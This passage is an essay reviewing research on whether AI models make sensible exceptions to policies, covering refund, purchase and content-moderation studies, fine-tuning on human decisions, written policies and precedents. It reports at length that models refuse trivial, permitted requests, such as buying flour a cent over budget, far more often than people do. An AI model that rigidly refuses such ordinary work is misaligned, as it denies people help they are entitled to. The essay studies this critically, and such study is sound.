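This average can be misleading. Suppose people refuse the six versions of a request 90%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. A model that always refuses differs from them by 50 percentage points on average. A model that refuses at random half the time differs by only about 27 points, even though its decisions don't depend on the case. The average distance can therefore fall a lot just because a model refuses less often.

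The measure also penalises consistency that companies want. A pizza chain would presumably give every customer 0.01 miles outside the zone the same answer, and most people said yes. A model that always accepts these customers' orders is about 40 points away from people, because about 40% of people refused. To match them exactly, it would have to refuse four in ten identical customers at random. For the chain, the distance at which most people switch from yes to no matters more than the exact split at shorter or longer distances.

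Only about 50 people judged each version, so the human refusal rates are rough. The researchers expected refusals to fall steadily as cases became milder. Refusals did not always follow that pattern, and the researchers re-sorted the versions by observed refusal rate. In the new order, people seem less forgiving of a university applicant who scored 690 on the SAT than of one who scored 490, under a policy that requires 1,000. This is more likely to be chance than a considered view about test scores.

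The models also saw only one policy at a time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, models judged more strictly when they saw one rule at a time, even when that rule was to respect the letter and spirit of instructions. The refusal rates might therefore be lower for a model that sees all of a shop's policies. The rates also describe models from 2024 and 2025, which their makers have since replaced.

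### Asking the model to reason differently

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. The researchers told GPT-4o to judge actions by their outcomes (consequentialism), by duties (deontology) or by the character they show (virtue ethics). GPT-4o still refused significantly more often than people in all but 5 of 180 comparisons. Under the consequentialist prompt, it answered that overspending by a cent could upset the friend, although a missing birthday cake would seem to be the worse outcome.

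Prompting GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step narrowed the average gap between it and people from 45.3 to 40.6 points. The model differed significantly from people in 51 of the 60 versions, down from all 60. Even that small gain may be overstated, because the researchers collected only 10 step-by-step answers per version, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones, and a smaller sample makes a real difference harder to detect.

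*Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) suggests that models can recognise a reason for an exception and still not act on it. Pattison and Manuali asked models for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimately imposed or open to justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason for breaking the rule, but they declined to help regardless. These rates are weak evidence of how models would behave at a returns desk, because a request to evade a rule may trigger a model's safety training in a way that a request to buy flour does not.

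Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, proposed a prompt that tackles this directly. The Rule-Intent Distinction prompt takes a model through four steps:

1. Separate the user's underlying goal from the explicit rule.
2. Classify the rule as a hard constraint, which safety, security, law or ethics makes inviolable, or as a soft guideline, such as a budget.
3. Compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it.
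4. Decide, and justify the decision by the classification and the comparison.

In one of Khan's scenarios, an employee needs a laptop that costs $1,501.50, but the budget is $1,500. GPT-4o refused to buy it when given an ordinary prompt, and refused at greater length when told to think step by step. When given the new prompt, it classified the budget as a soft guideline and bought the laptop.

Over 20 scenarios, GPT-4o gave the answer Khan counted as human-aligned 95% of the time with this prompt, 80% with the ordinary prompt and 75% with step-by-step reasoning. The gap between 95% and 80% is three scenarios, which could easily be chance. Khan chose the human-aligned answers in advance instead of collecting them from participants. Since GPT-4o scored 80% with the ordinary prompt, most of these scenarios did not provoke the rigidity that DiSorbo and colleagues found.

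Khan built each scenario as a conflict between a literal rule and common sense, so a prompt that merely encouraged leniency might have scored well too. Khan didn't include milder and more serious versions of the scenarios, which would have tested this. The best evidence that the new prompt did more than encourage leniency is the one scenario it got "wrong", in which a user asks a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan's answer key counted agreeing as correct, but GPT-4o treated the rule as a hard constraint and refused. Khan calls this a desirable failure. That may be right, but if so, the answer key was a poor guide to what the model should do.

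The prompt is still worth trying, since it takes almost no effort. Its weak point is the second step, where the model decides for itself which of the company's rules are binding.

### Labels and explanations

DiSorbo and colleagues also fine-tuned models on people's answers. Each training example was a scenario paired with one participant's answer. They trained one set of models on only the yes or no, and the other on the yes or no followed by the participant's explanation, about 18 words in all.

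The arithmetic of training shows why yes-or-no labels can teach a model more than the majority view. Suppose a share q of people say yes to a version, and the model says yes with probability p. Training penalises the model for giving low probability to the answers people gave. The average penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope of the penalty with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is zero when p = q, where the penalty is smallest. With enough examples and training, a model trained on decisions in which 92% of people buy the flour should output yes 92% of the time.

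DiSorbo and colleagues report these average distances from people's refusal rates:

| Model | Remedy | Distance in points | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 45.3 | None |
| GPT-4o-mini | Step-by-step reasoning | 40.6 | None |
| GPT-4o | None | 42.6 | None |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on labels | 29.3 | 303 answers to each of 4 scenarios |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning on explanations | 15.9 | 50 answers to each of 5 scenarios |
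| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 37.4 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fine-tuning on labels | 16.2 | 303 answers to each of 10 scenarios |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fine-tuning on explanations | 21.9 | 303 answers to each of 10 scenarios |

Fine-tuning brought both models much closer to people's decisions than prompting did. An earlier version of the paper, which reported fine-tuning only for GPT-4o, concluded that explanations were critical because a model has to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. The Gemini results don't support this, since Gemini came closer to people's decisions when it was trained on labels alone than when explanations were included.

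The Gemini comparison is also fairer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejects training sets that it flags for too many breaches of its usage policies, and it rejected most of the researchers' scenarios. The GPT-4o models trained with and without explanations therefore also differed in how many answers they were trained on and which scenarios those answers covered. The set with explanations had one extra scenario, the flour purchase, in which the fine-tuned model almost always bought at a cent over the limit. Google's service accepted everything, so both Gemini sets had answers from the same people on the same scenarios.

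Explanations might even make it harder for a model to learn people's decisions, because only the first word of an 18-word answer is the decision, and much of the training goes into learning how people phrase their reasons. That is a guess, but the fine-tuned models did learn the phrasing. One of GPT-4o's new reasons for buying the flour was "It's only a penny more". The researchers also used another model to represent the meaning of each explanation numerically, then compared the average for people with the average for the fine-tuned models. The similarity was between 0.99 and 1 in every scenario. However, a model can learn to give reasons that sound like people's without basing its decisions on them.

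Even a company that trains its model only on labels can first use people's explanations to remove decisions made for irrelevant reasons, such as a refund given because the customer was charming.

A difference in temperature settings could have exaggerated the gains. The researchers ran most of the original models at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time, and the fine-tuned ones at the default setting, which allows some randomness. As the coin-tossing model shows, randomness alone can bring refusal rates closer to people's. When the researchers reran the label-trained models at zero, each one nearly always refused or nearly always allowed a given version. Overall, GPT-4o refused 54.2% of requests and Gemini 61.7%, so both had become more lenient even without the default setting's randomness.

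### Did the models learn judgement or just leniency?

The distances after fine-tuning were measured on the same scenarios the models had trained on, and largely against the same people's answers. A model could do well on this test by memorising roughly how often people refuse each version. That wouldn't help a shop, whose next customer will have a problem that isn't in the training data.

The more important test is whether what a model learned in one scenario transfers to others. DiSorbo and colleagues took the five GPT-4o models that had learned from explanations, each trained on a single scenario, and tested each on the other nine. A model that had seen only decisions about flour, for example, had to decide about loans, late papers and pizza. The average distance from people was 24.5 points, worse than the 15.9 points on familiar scenarios but much better than the original model's 42.6.

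It is also close to what the coin-tossing model achieved in the invented example, so the models might simply have learned to say yes more often. To check this, the researchers compared the model's refusal rate for each version with people's rate for a different version, for example matching flour at $25 with flour at $10.01, and recalculated the average distance. Six versions can be arranged in 720 ways. If a model had become equally lenient about everything, shuffling would make no difference. For both the GPT-4o and the Gemini models, the true order gave a smaller distance than nearly every shuffled one.

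The check shows that the models' refusals followed people's to some extent, but not that they followed closely enough. Suppose a model refuses the most serious version 55% of the time and the mildest 45%, while people refuse them 90% and 10% of the time. The model's refusal rate rises with seriousness, as people's does, so it could pass the shuffling test while approving almost half of the requests that people overwhelmingly reject.

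A better comparison would be with a baseline that refuses every new request at the average rate in the training data. A model that clearly beat this baseline on new scenarios would have learned something about which exceptions people make, as well as how many. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) uses the spread of answers in the training data as a baseline for a similar reason.

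Research on simulating surveys gives some support for transfer. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) trained models on people's answers from 170 studies and tested them on 40 others. The spread of the best model's answers differed from that of people's answers by a score of 0.151, compared with a best achievable score of about 0.125. But accuracy on individual answers, which is what a customer cares about, did not necessarily improve.

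Transfer also seems to depend on how closely the topics are related. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that models carried human answer patterns over to new questions in the same domain, but that results across topics were less predictable. Some models lost abilities unrelated to the training, such as creativity. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) found that training on small human samples made models' answers more like people's, but none of the fine-tuned models accurately reproduced the original experiment's statistical results. The overall spread of answers can look right even when the relationships between causes and answers are wrong. A refund model with this error might grant the right number of exceptions, but to the wrong customers.

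Fifty examples are too few to teach a model much about fairness. It seems more likely that GPT-4o could already identify trivial violations to some extent, because of the text it was trained on, and that fine-tuning made it more likely to use this ability. That would explain why training on decisions about flour carried over to decisions about pizza. It would also mean that the quality of the exceptions depends largely on what the model had learned before it was fine-tuned on the company's examples.

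### Lay people, experts and predictions

The 303 participants were not loan officers, professors or welfare counsellors, and their decisions affected no one. A counsellor who gives food stamps to a family over the income limit may have to justify it to an auditor. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals might follow policy more closely, and that people in other countries might make exceptions in different cases. They expect their method to work equally well with specialists' decisions, but they haven't tested this.

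Training may have the greatest advantage over a prompt when the decisions come from specialists. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* argues that a prompt can include only the part of an expert's intuition that the expert can put into words, whereas a model can learn the rest from the expert's decisions. An experienced refund agent who can tell a manufacturing fault from wear may find it equally hard to explain how. On the paper's six financial tasks, GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 and cost 43% more, so waiting for a better general model did not help much.

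If a company wants the ordinary person's view, it might be able to have a model predict that view instead of collecting it from people. Early models were poor at this kind of prediction, which is a different task from deciding whether to allow an exception. *When to Make Exceptions*, a 2022 paper by Jin, Levine and colleagues, tested whether models could tell when people would permit someone to break a rule. A prompt based on theories of moral reasoning beat seven existing models by 6.2% on a combined measure of accuracy. DiSorbo and colleagues describe the models of that period as close to chance, often predicting that people would always allow violations or never allow them.

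Later models do better at predicting what lay people find reasonable. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person* (originally called *The Silicon Reasonable Person*), repeated three experiments with language models in place of participants. In one experiment, people had rated how negligent someone was for skipping a safety precaution, on a 21-point scale. They rated the person 4.98 points more negligent when 90% of people took the precaution than when 10% did. They rated the person only 1.1 points more negligent when the precaution was cheap enough to be worth taking, a difference that could be due to chance. Legal textbooks stress the cost of a precaution, so a model that had only memorised them should have given cost more weight than how common the precaution was.

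Arbel had seven models play the parts of 99 invented people and ran each judgement in a fresh session so that a model couldn't adjust its answers for consistency. Together the models ranked the two factors as people had, but they exaggerated the effect of both. Common practice moved their ratings by 9.71 points, and cost moved them by 4.41. In the earlier version of the study, older models had erred in the opposite direction, with common practice moving their ratings by only 2.6 points. A company therefore couldn't assume that a correction made for one model would suit the next.

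That weakness matters a great deal for exceptions. A model that captures that people care about the size of a violation, but not how much, will rate $10.25 as worse than $10.01 without identifying the price at which most people stop buying the flour.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models directly about 25 quantities, such as how many weeks a customer may reasonably take to return a product when the warranty doesn't say. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest gave an ideal one. The researchers conclude that the models broadly tracked people's sense of what is reasonable, and that none of the models' typical answers was wildly different from people's.

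This seems generous for at least one question. The median person thought the government could reasonably detain an immigrant for 10 days before removal, while the models' median was 90. Several of the models' answers also leaned towards companies. Their answers were 5% for the share of profits a car manufacturer should reasonably spend on extra safety features, compared with people's 15%, and 12 months for the reasonable length of a non-compete agreement, compared with people's 6. The researchers treat this bias as a preliminary finding because they did not choose the questions to test for it, but a retailer's customers would still have reason to worry about it.

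The models' answers varied much less than people's. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, nearly all the models answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues object that this treats a standard as if it were a rule. For a company that has to treat customers alike, some uniformity is welcome if people would accept the uniform answer. The researchers told the models to give a number without any reasoning and gave them no details of a case, so the experiment can't show how they would respond to a particular tenant's circumstances.

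### Customers who invent an excuse

The shirt scenario in the exceptions study states that the shirt was torn when the customer received it, so participants never had to decide whether the customer was telling the truth. A doctor's note confirms that the university applicant was ill on the day of the test. Only the passenger's word supports the story about the airline passenger's father, but participants could not ask for proof. Fine-tuning on these answers teaches a model which excuses are good enough if they are true, but a refund agent also has to judge whether they are true.

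Elkan's formula for weighing a classifier's errors applies here too. If refusing an honest customer is twice as bad as refunding a dishonest one, the shop should grant the refund whenever the chance that the customer is honest exceeds one third. So if 90 of the 100 customers who report a torn shirt each month are honest, it should refund all 100.

Now suppose someone posts on a forum that the shop's system accepts this excuse, and 300 customers use it the next month. If 90 are still honest, the chance that any one of them is honest has fallen to 30%, and refusing everyone is now the better choice under the same formula. Each message looks the same as before, so the shop can't detect the change by judging each case separately. A model that gives everyone the same answer also makes a successful excuse easy to find and share. Human agents might become suspicious after reading the same story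 several times in a morning, but they might also start to disbelieve honest customers.

Refusing all 300 would be harsh on the 90. A sensible agent would ask for a photo or check the delivery record. That requires a conversation, and DiSorbo and colleagues studied only single decisions. They leave longer exchanges, in which users may manipulate the model, to future research.

*PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests support agents in such conversations. A model with a written policy and access to records talks to a simulated customer for up to 24 agent messages. In 12 of the 132 cases the customer misremembers a fact that the record contradicts, and in 5 the right action depends on whether the customer keeps pushing. In a pilot with one model, the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy let the agent offer to pass a refused case to a manager. This result is mildly reassuring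 about customer pressure. But a record can expose a false delivery date more easily than a false story about a torn shirt, because nobody photographed the shirt at the warehouse.

A model can also wrongly grant an exception when nobody is lying. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of how models apply written safety policies, found that models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, but missed context that ruled it out. For example, a customer might write that the parcel was torn but the shirt was fine until its first wash. A model could refund the shirt as damaged in delivery because the message contains the word "torn". Fine-tuning a model to be more forgiving might make this mistake more common, although nobody has tested that on these cases.

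A memory of past cases would help the system notice a sudden run of identical stories, but *MemEvoBench* (2026) lists several dangers of memory in customer service. An agent that remembers refunding small amounts to save money may turn this into a general rule and encourage abuse. One that remembers a forum post about cheats may automatically reject anyone who returns a lot of goods.

The company could train the model on records of real claims rather than on agents' answers about what they would do if the shirt had arrived torn. The records could include what evidence the agents asked for, whom they believed and, where anyone later found out, whether they were right.

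## Putting the nuance into the policy text

Training on real claims requires good records, and the company has to retrain the model when its policy changes. It could instead ask its best agents how they decide hard cases and write their answers into the returns policy.

Under policy-as-prompt, the company's software sends the model the policy and the claim, with a list of permitted answers such as "refund", "refuse" and "pass to an agent". The model returns one of these answers in a fixed format, perhaps with a reason, and ordinary code issues the refund or closes the request. The model has no record of earlier claims unless the company includes one in the prompt, so any judgement missing from the prompt has to come from the model's general training.

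The company can write judgement down as a reason for the policy ("we resell returned shirts as new"), a detailed rule ("a split along a seam counts as a manufacturing fault"), a listed exception ("accept a shirt that arrived torn") or a past decision ("in March we refunded a customer whose collar had split in the post"). Rules and exceptions cover the cases somebody foresaw, while reasons and past decisions might also help with other cases, if the model can work out what they imply.

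### Reasons, rules and exceptions on Bluesky

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared these forms on posts from the social media platform Bluesky. Their test set, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts in four equal groups: random posts, posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful, similar posts that it had not labelled, and posts from verified organisations such as newspapers and government bodies. Two of the researchers labelled every post as safe or unsafe, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe.

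The researchers divided Bluesky's policy into three parts: short definitions of the harm labels (242 words), community guidelines that explain the reasons for moderation (1,574 words), and detailed rules with their exceptions (1,198 words). One exception to the "rude" label allows crude language used to vent about a situation without attacking anyone. Each model judged the posts with the definitions alone, with the definitions and guidelines, with the definitions and detailed rules, and with all three parts.

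The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe posts that the system flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a system that flagged nothing would be right about 97.3% of random posts. Its recall and F1 would be zero. With the full policy, the systems scored as follows on random posts:

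| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's deployed service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini isn't the better choice for every platform, even though its F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's deployed service. In round numbers, Gemini found 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged 15 safe ones, while Bluesky's service found 3 and wrongly flagged none. Gemini therefore caught about 15 more violations but also made about 15 more false positives. If a false positive does more harm than a missed violation, as Elkan's formula allows, Bluesky's service does less harm overall.

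The extra false positives are probably acceptable for Bluesky, because its moderators often just attach a warning label to a post. False positives would do more harm on a platform that deletes posts. The deployed service also seems to be set to apply labels cautiously. For instance, it applies the self-harm label only when a commercial image classifier gives a score of at least 0.96. A lower threshold might have raised the service's F1, so the comparison is with the service as Bluesky runs it, not with the best a classifier could do.

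The differences between prompts matter more for the question of nuance. Models given only the definitions flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. The detailed rules helped every model. They roughly halved the share of posts flagged, which brought the better models close to the human rate, and raised F1 by up to 25%. The community guidelines helped some models, particularly the Qwen family, but adding them to the detailed rules slightly increased flagging again.

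This doesn't show that reasons are useless. Bluesky's guidelines mix broad principles, such as "Safety First", with lists of banned conduct, and they weren't written to explain why a particular label has the limits it has. "We resell returned shirts as new" is a much more specific reason, and ModerationBench doesn't test reasons of that kind.

The extra text changed few decisions. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict on 95% of random posts whichever prompt it had, and Qwen3.5 did so on 96%. But violations are so rare that changing the verdict on one or two posts in a hundred can remove a large share of the false positives.

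No professional moderators took part in this study, so the researchers set the human standard themselves. They labelled posts using Bluesky's official definitions and their own decisions about hard cases such as figurative threats. They also put together the detailed rules in the prompt. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers had Claude draft rules from the image classifier's documentation and added phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. Both the prompt and the labelling guidelines allow strong language that isn't aimed at anyone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models moving closer to one team's reading of the policy. The shirt company would benefit from this if the team were its own senior agents.

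A model may also misapply an exception that has been written down. *SafePyramid* gave models conversations and policies of about 20 rules each, and counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the rules that the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best model, did this in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, and in 35.3% when some created exceptions or extra conditions. When the researchers rewrote the policies in invented terminology, so that the model couldn't rely on familiar ideas of safety, the figure fell to 12.9%.

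The test is severe because small errors on single rules add up over about 20 rules, and a shop that needs only a yes or no would see fewer mistakes. But the drop from 54.0% to 35.3% concerns the clauses a company would add to make its policy more humane.

The choice of model can matter as much as the policy text. Meta trained Llama Guard 4 to detect a fixed list of harms. On random Bluesky posts, it scored an F1 of 0.14 with that list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that training a model on one fixed scheme makes it hard to steer with another.

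### Past decisions as precedents

The alternative to a longer rulebook is to give the model examples of past decisions. Majumdar and colleagues modelled their experiment on the contrast between civil-law systems, which rely mainly on written codes, and common-law systems, which also rely on earlier rulings. In the version based on precedents, they gave the models the label definitions, ten posts for each label that Bluesky's service had moderated, and ten safe posts.

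The best set of precedents did almost as well as the full written policy, with an F1 of 0.59 for Gemini against 0.60. Despite similar F1 scores, some models differed in strictness between the two approaches. Gemma 4 found 92% of unsafe posts with precedents, up from 67% with instructions, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. Precedents also cost more because the model has to process the extra posts and images each time. The cost of running Gemini rose by a factor of 2.7 and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by a factor of 32, while Gemma ran about six and a half times slower.

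Most surprisingly, the models did worst when the researchers chose precedents as a lawyer would, by picking the posts most similar to the one under review. The models then wrongly flagged 28.7% of safe random posts on average, compared with 13.6% when the precedents were the posts most typical of each label. Even precedents picked at random led to fewer errors than the most similar posts. Many of the errors were harmless posts marked as rude.

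The researchers suspect that models match superficial features of the wording or image. The precedents supplied may also be to blame. The harmful examples closely resembled the post under review, but the safe ones all came from organisations such as newspapers and universities. A model deciding whether a sarcastic reply is rude would be given ten similar replies that Bluesky had labelled and perhaps a few unlabelled press releases, but no sarcastic reply that a moderator had read and allowed. A shop that uses precedents should therefore include near misses, such as one torn shirt it refunded and another it didn't, and state the fact that made the difference.

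Two studies from November 2026 suggest further trouble with precedents. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested three models on refund, warranty and claim requests under written rules. In close cases, seeing the recorded outcomes of similar past requests made the models more likely to reach the same outcome. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the effect was tens of percentage points when the past cases were close variants of the request. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect in the two models tested for it, possibly because a stronger earlier claim makes the present one look weak.

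A wrongly recorded decision can therefore spread to new customers. This is a practical worry: of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, ModerationBench judged 16% to be safe.

Correct decisions can mislead models too. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) had models decide which items in a queue to release. After correctly releasing one item, some models became more likely to release a similar-looking but restricted item, apparently because they copied their earlier action instead of checking the new item's status. For most of the affected models, a single release was enough to cause the effect, and stating each item's status explicitly removed it. The equivalent fix for a returns desk would be to state each claim's status in the prompt, such as "damaged on arrival: not confirmed", so that the model doesn't have to infer it from the claim's similarity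 to the last one.

### A policy reader in use

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal system of this kind, called Safety Reasoner, that the company runs on its own products. Among other things, the tool checks the output of OpenAI's image and video generators and blocks violations as they occur. The gpt-oss-safeguard models are a version of it that anyone can download.

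OpenAI often launches a product under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns what the risks are. Having Safety Reasoner check everything would take a lot of computing power, so small, fast classifiers first pick out the content worth examining. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

The system still depends on labels. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the verdicts of human experts on policy-labelling tasks, so it learned how to read policies from people's decisions. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

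OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends building a policy from four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't violate it, and four to six short examples near the boundary. It also advises drafters to state which policy takes precedence when two conflict, avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and send ambiguous cases to a person. But drafters use "usually" to leave room for exceptions they haven't thought of, and without it they must either list the exceptions or rely on the person who reviews ambiguous cases.

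The guide also says that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) seem to work best, although the model can handle about 10,000, and that adding more policies slightly reduces accuracy. Meta's policies, at more than 26,000 words, are far longer than the guide recommends. In ModerationBench, however, a policy of roughly 3,000 words worked better than one of 242. The models and tasks were different, so a company would have to test several lengths on its own cases.

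OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which a model had to classify each text correctly under several policies at once. The larger safeguard model did so 46.3% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per text, so the error rate for a single policy is unknown. OpenAI also warns that the safeguard models' written reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy.

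### When models read the same rule differently

A more detailed policy can also give models more to disagree about. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 chose the same label for most of the posts in ModerationBench. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different passages of the policy. On posts that Gemma labelled rude and Qwen labelled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions, although both models had both passages in the prompt. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision, and they agreed with each other on only 40% of these posts.

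*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such disagreement is. The researchers adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and had five models judge whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed in 94% of conversations about a rule that responses must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", compared with 24% for a rule against torture and slavery.

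These figures include every case in which only one of the five models disagreed. The models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, are also small and old by current standards. Still, 94% is surprisingly high for a principle that hardly anyone opposes.

This may be partly because most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If a user asks for a soup recipe and gets one, the response arguably breaks the rule because it never recognises a right to equality, but it arguably complies because nothing in it conflicts with equality. Models may therefore disagree about whether the response complies without disagreeing about equality. He et al. note that methods for training models on such principles do not explicitly check whether a rule applies to the situation.

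### Instructions for reading, and clearer rules

The researchers tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was canons of construction, which are conventions judges use to read legal texts. The second was rewriting rules that cause problems, as legislatures and agencies do.

They measured disagreement by entropy. If a share p of the readers say that a response complies, the entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

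It is 0 when all the readers agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five models, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

For the first remedy, the researchers took the five rules that divided the models most and told all the models to read them in the same way, trying 12 different instructions. A narrow one was to apply the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore any wider aim. A broad one was to consider what a reasonable designer of the rule would have wanted, which is close to Aristotle's advice to decide as the lawmaker would have done.

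The best instruction for each rule reduced average entropy by a quarter to a third. For the equality rule, entropy fell from 0.81 to 0.55, which still leaves plenty of disagreement. The best instruction also varied by rule. The broad reading cut disagreement from 0.59 to 0.40 on a rule against making assumptions about the user, but had no effect on a rule about preferring human control. The researchers chose the best instructions using the same conversations on which they measured the gains, so a company should expect somewhat smaller gains on new cases. Models can also interpret the reading instruction itself differently.

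Without any instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average. This fits poorly with the idea that language models are formalists, though the rules are so vague that their literal wording gives little guidance.

Rewriting produced much larger reductions. The researchers trained a small model to revise rules, rewarding it when different readings of the new rule led to the same verdict and when it changed little of the original text. They tested the revisions on 5,000 conversations:

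| Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
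| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Three of the five revisions turn a requirement into a prohibition. This solves the problem of the soup recipe, which neither opposes nor condones slavery. It also weakens the rule, because a response that describes slavery without criticising it arguably breaks the original but complies with the revision. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but someone responsible for the rule might disagree.

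The entropy figures in the table come from one model following the 12 reading instructions in turn. They show that the new wording leaves that model less room for interpretation, but not that the five models would now agree.

A simpler method, in which a model proposes clearer wording over several rounds, turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include an original "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Readers can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but the seven people overwhelmingly judged that the rule's meaning had changed. This shows the danger of pursuing agreement for its own sake, and the researchers concluded that a person should review any revised rule.

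The shirt company could use the same technique on a smaller scale. It could have several models apply a draft policy to a few hundred old claims, then look at the claims where their decisions differ. The policy text may be unclear in those cases, and a person who knows what the company wants can decide how to fix it.

### What a community does besides applying rules

Neumann and colleagues argue that even a clear, well-tested prompt would leave out much of what moderators do, because moderation is a way for a community to govern itself. Moderators argue over hard cases, members appeal decisions, and the meaning of the rules shifts as the community changes. In groups run by volunteers, moderators usually write the rules they apply, and learn which ones need changing by handling cases. If a model takes over the cases, they lose that knowledge. They may also start wording the rules to suit the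 model, and keep the prompt secret so that nobody can use it to evade moderation.

The results from ModerationBench weaken one part of this critique. Neumann and colleagues consider prompts too unreliable to govern a model's behaviour, but the models' verdicts stayed largely stable as the policy text grew, and the better models came much closer to the human labels than Bluesky's service did. However, the benchmark used ordinary posts and did not test whether users could trick the models with hidden instructions, which is one of the critique's main technical objections.

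The benchmark supports the critics' point about deliberation, because its labels were reached by deliberation. The two labellers began with a trial of 100 posts, discussed every disagreement and wrote a shared set of guidelines. They then disagreed about 31 of the 1,000 random posts, more than the 27 they finally judged unsafe. They settled 21 of these disagreements by discussion, improving the guidelines as they went, and left 10 to a third person. The models were tested on matching the resulting labels, and they showed that they can often apply a reading people have agreed on, but they had no part in reaching it.

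The models and the labellers also saw each post without the conversation around it. An insult between friends then looks much like one between strangers, and a volunteer moderator who knows both people would have an advantage that the benchmark can't measure. The researchers didn't test what happens when a platform changes its policy, although they expect written instructions to be easier to update than a trained classifier.

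The critique is weaker against a large platform than against a volunteer group. Much of Bluesky's automated moderation already depends on a commercial classifier and fixed thresholds, and members would find it hard to debate whether a score of 0.96 is the right threshold for self-harm. They could debate a written policy, as long as the platform published it and considered their objections.

A volunteer group has more to lose, but it can use a model and still deliberate. Its moderators could go on deciding a regular sample of cases without seeing the model's verdicts, discuss the ones on which they disagree with each other or with the model, and amend the prompt. They would also need to keep every old version of the prompt, so that a member who appeals against a decision made in March can find out which rules the model had then. Palla and colleagues list the difficulty of tracking changes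 to prompts among the obstacles to holding such systems accountable.

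## When people disagree: whose judgement the system should copy

Two labellers can talk through their disagreements, as the ModerationBench team did, but a shirt company with 200 refund agents can't do that for every claim. If 120 agents would refund a particular shirt and 80 would refuse, the company has to pick one answer for its software, and the sensible choice depends partly on why the agents disagree.

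### Noise, missing information and values

Some disagreement between agents is noise, meaning that the same person would decide differently on another occasion. An agent who refuses a refund just before lunch might have granted it an hour later. Agents may also disagree because they lack information. If nobody knows whether the customer has worn the shirt, one agent will assume so and another won't. But agents who know all the facts and give the same answers week after week can still disagree because they have different values about how much a company owes an unlucky customer.

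The company can reduce noise by averaging several agents' decisions, and it can fill in missing facts by checking the delivery record. Neither step settles a difference in values, and asking more agents only gives a more precise estimate of how many hold each view.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research to pull these sources apart:

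observed label = true label + difficulty of the item + the person's stable tendency + noise on the occasion

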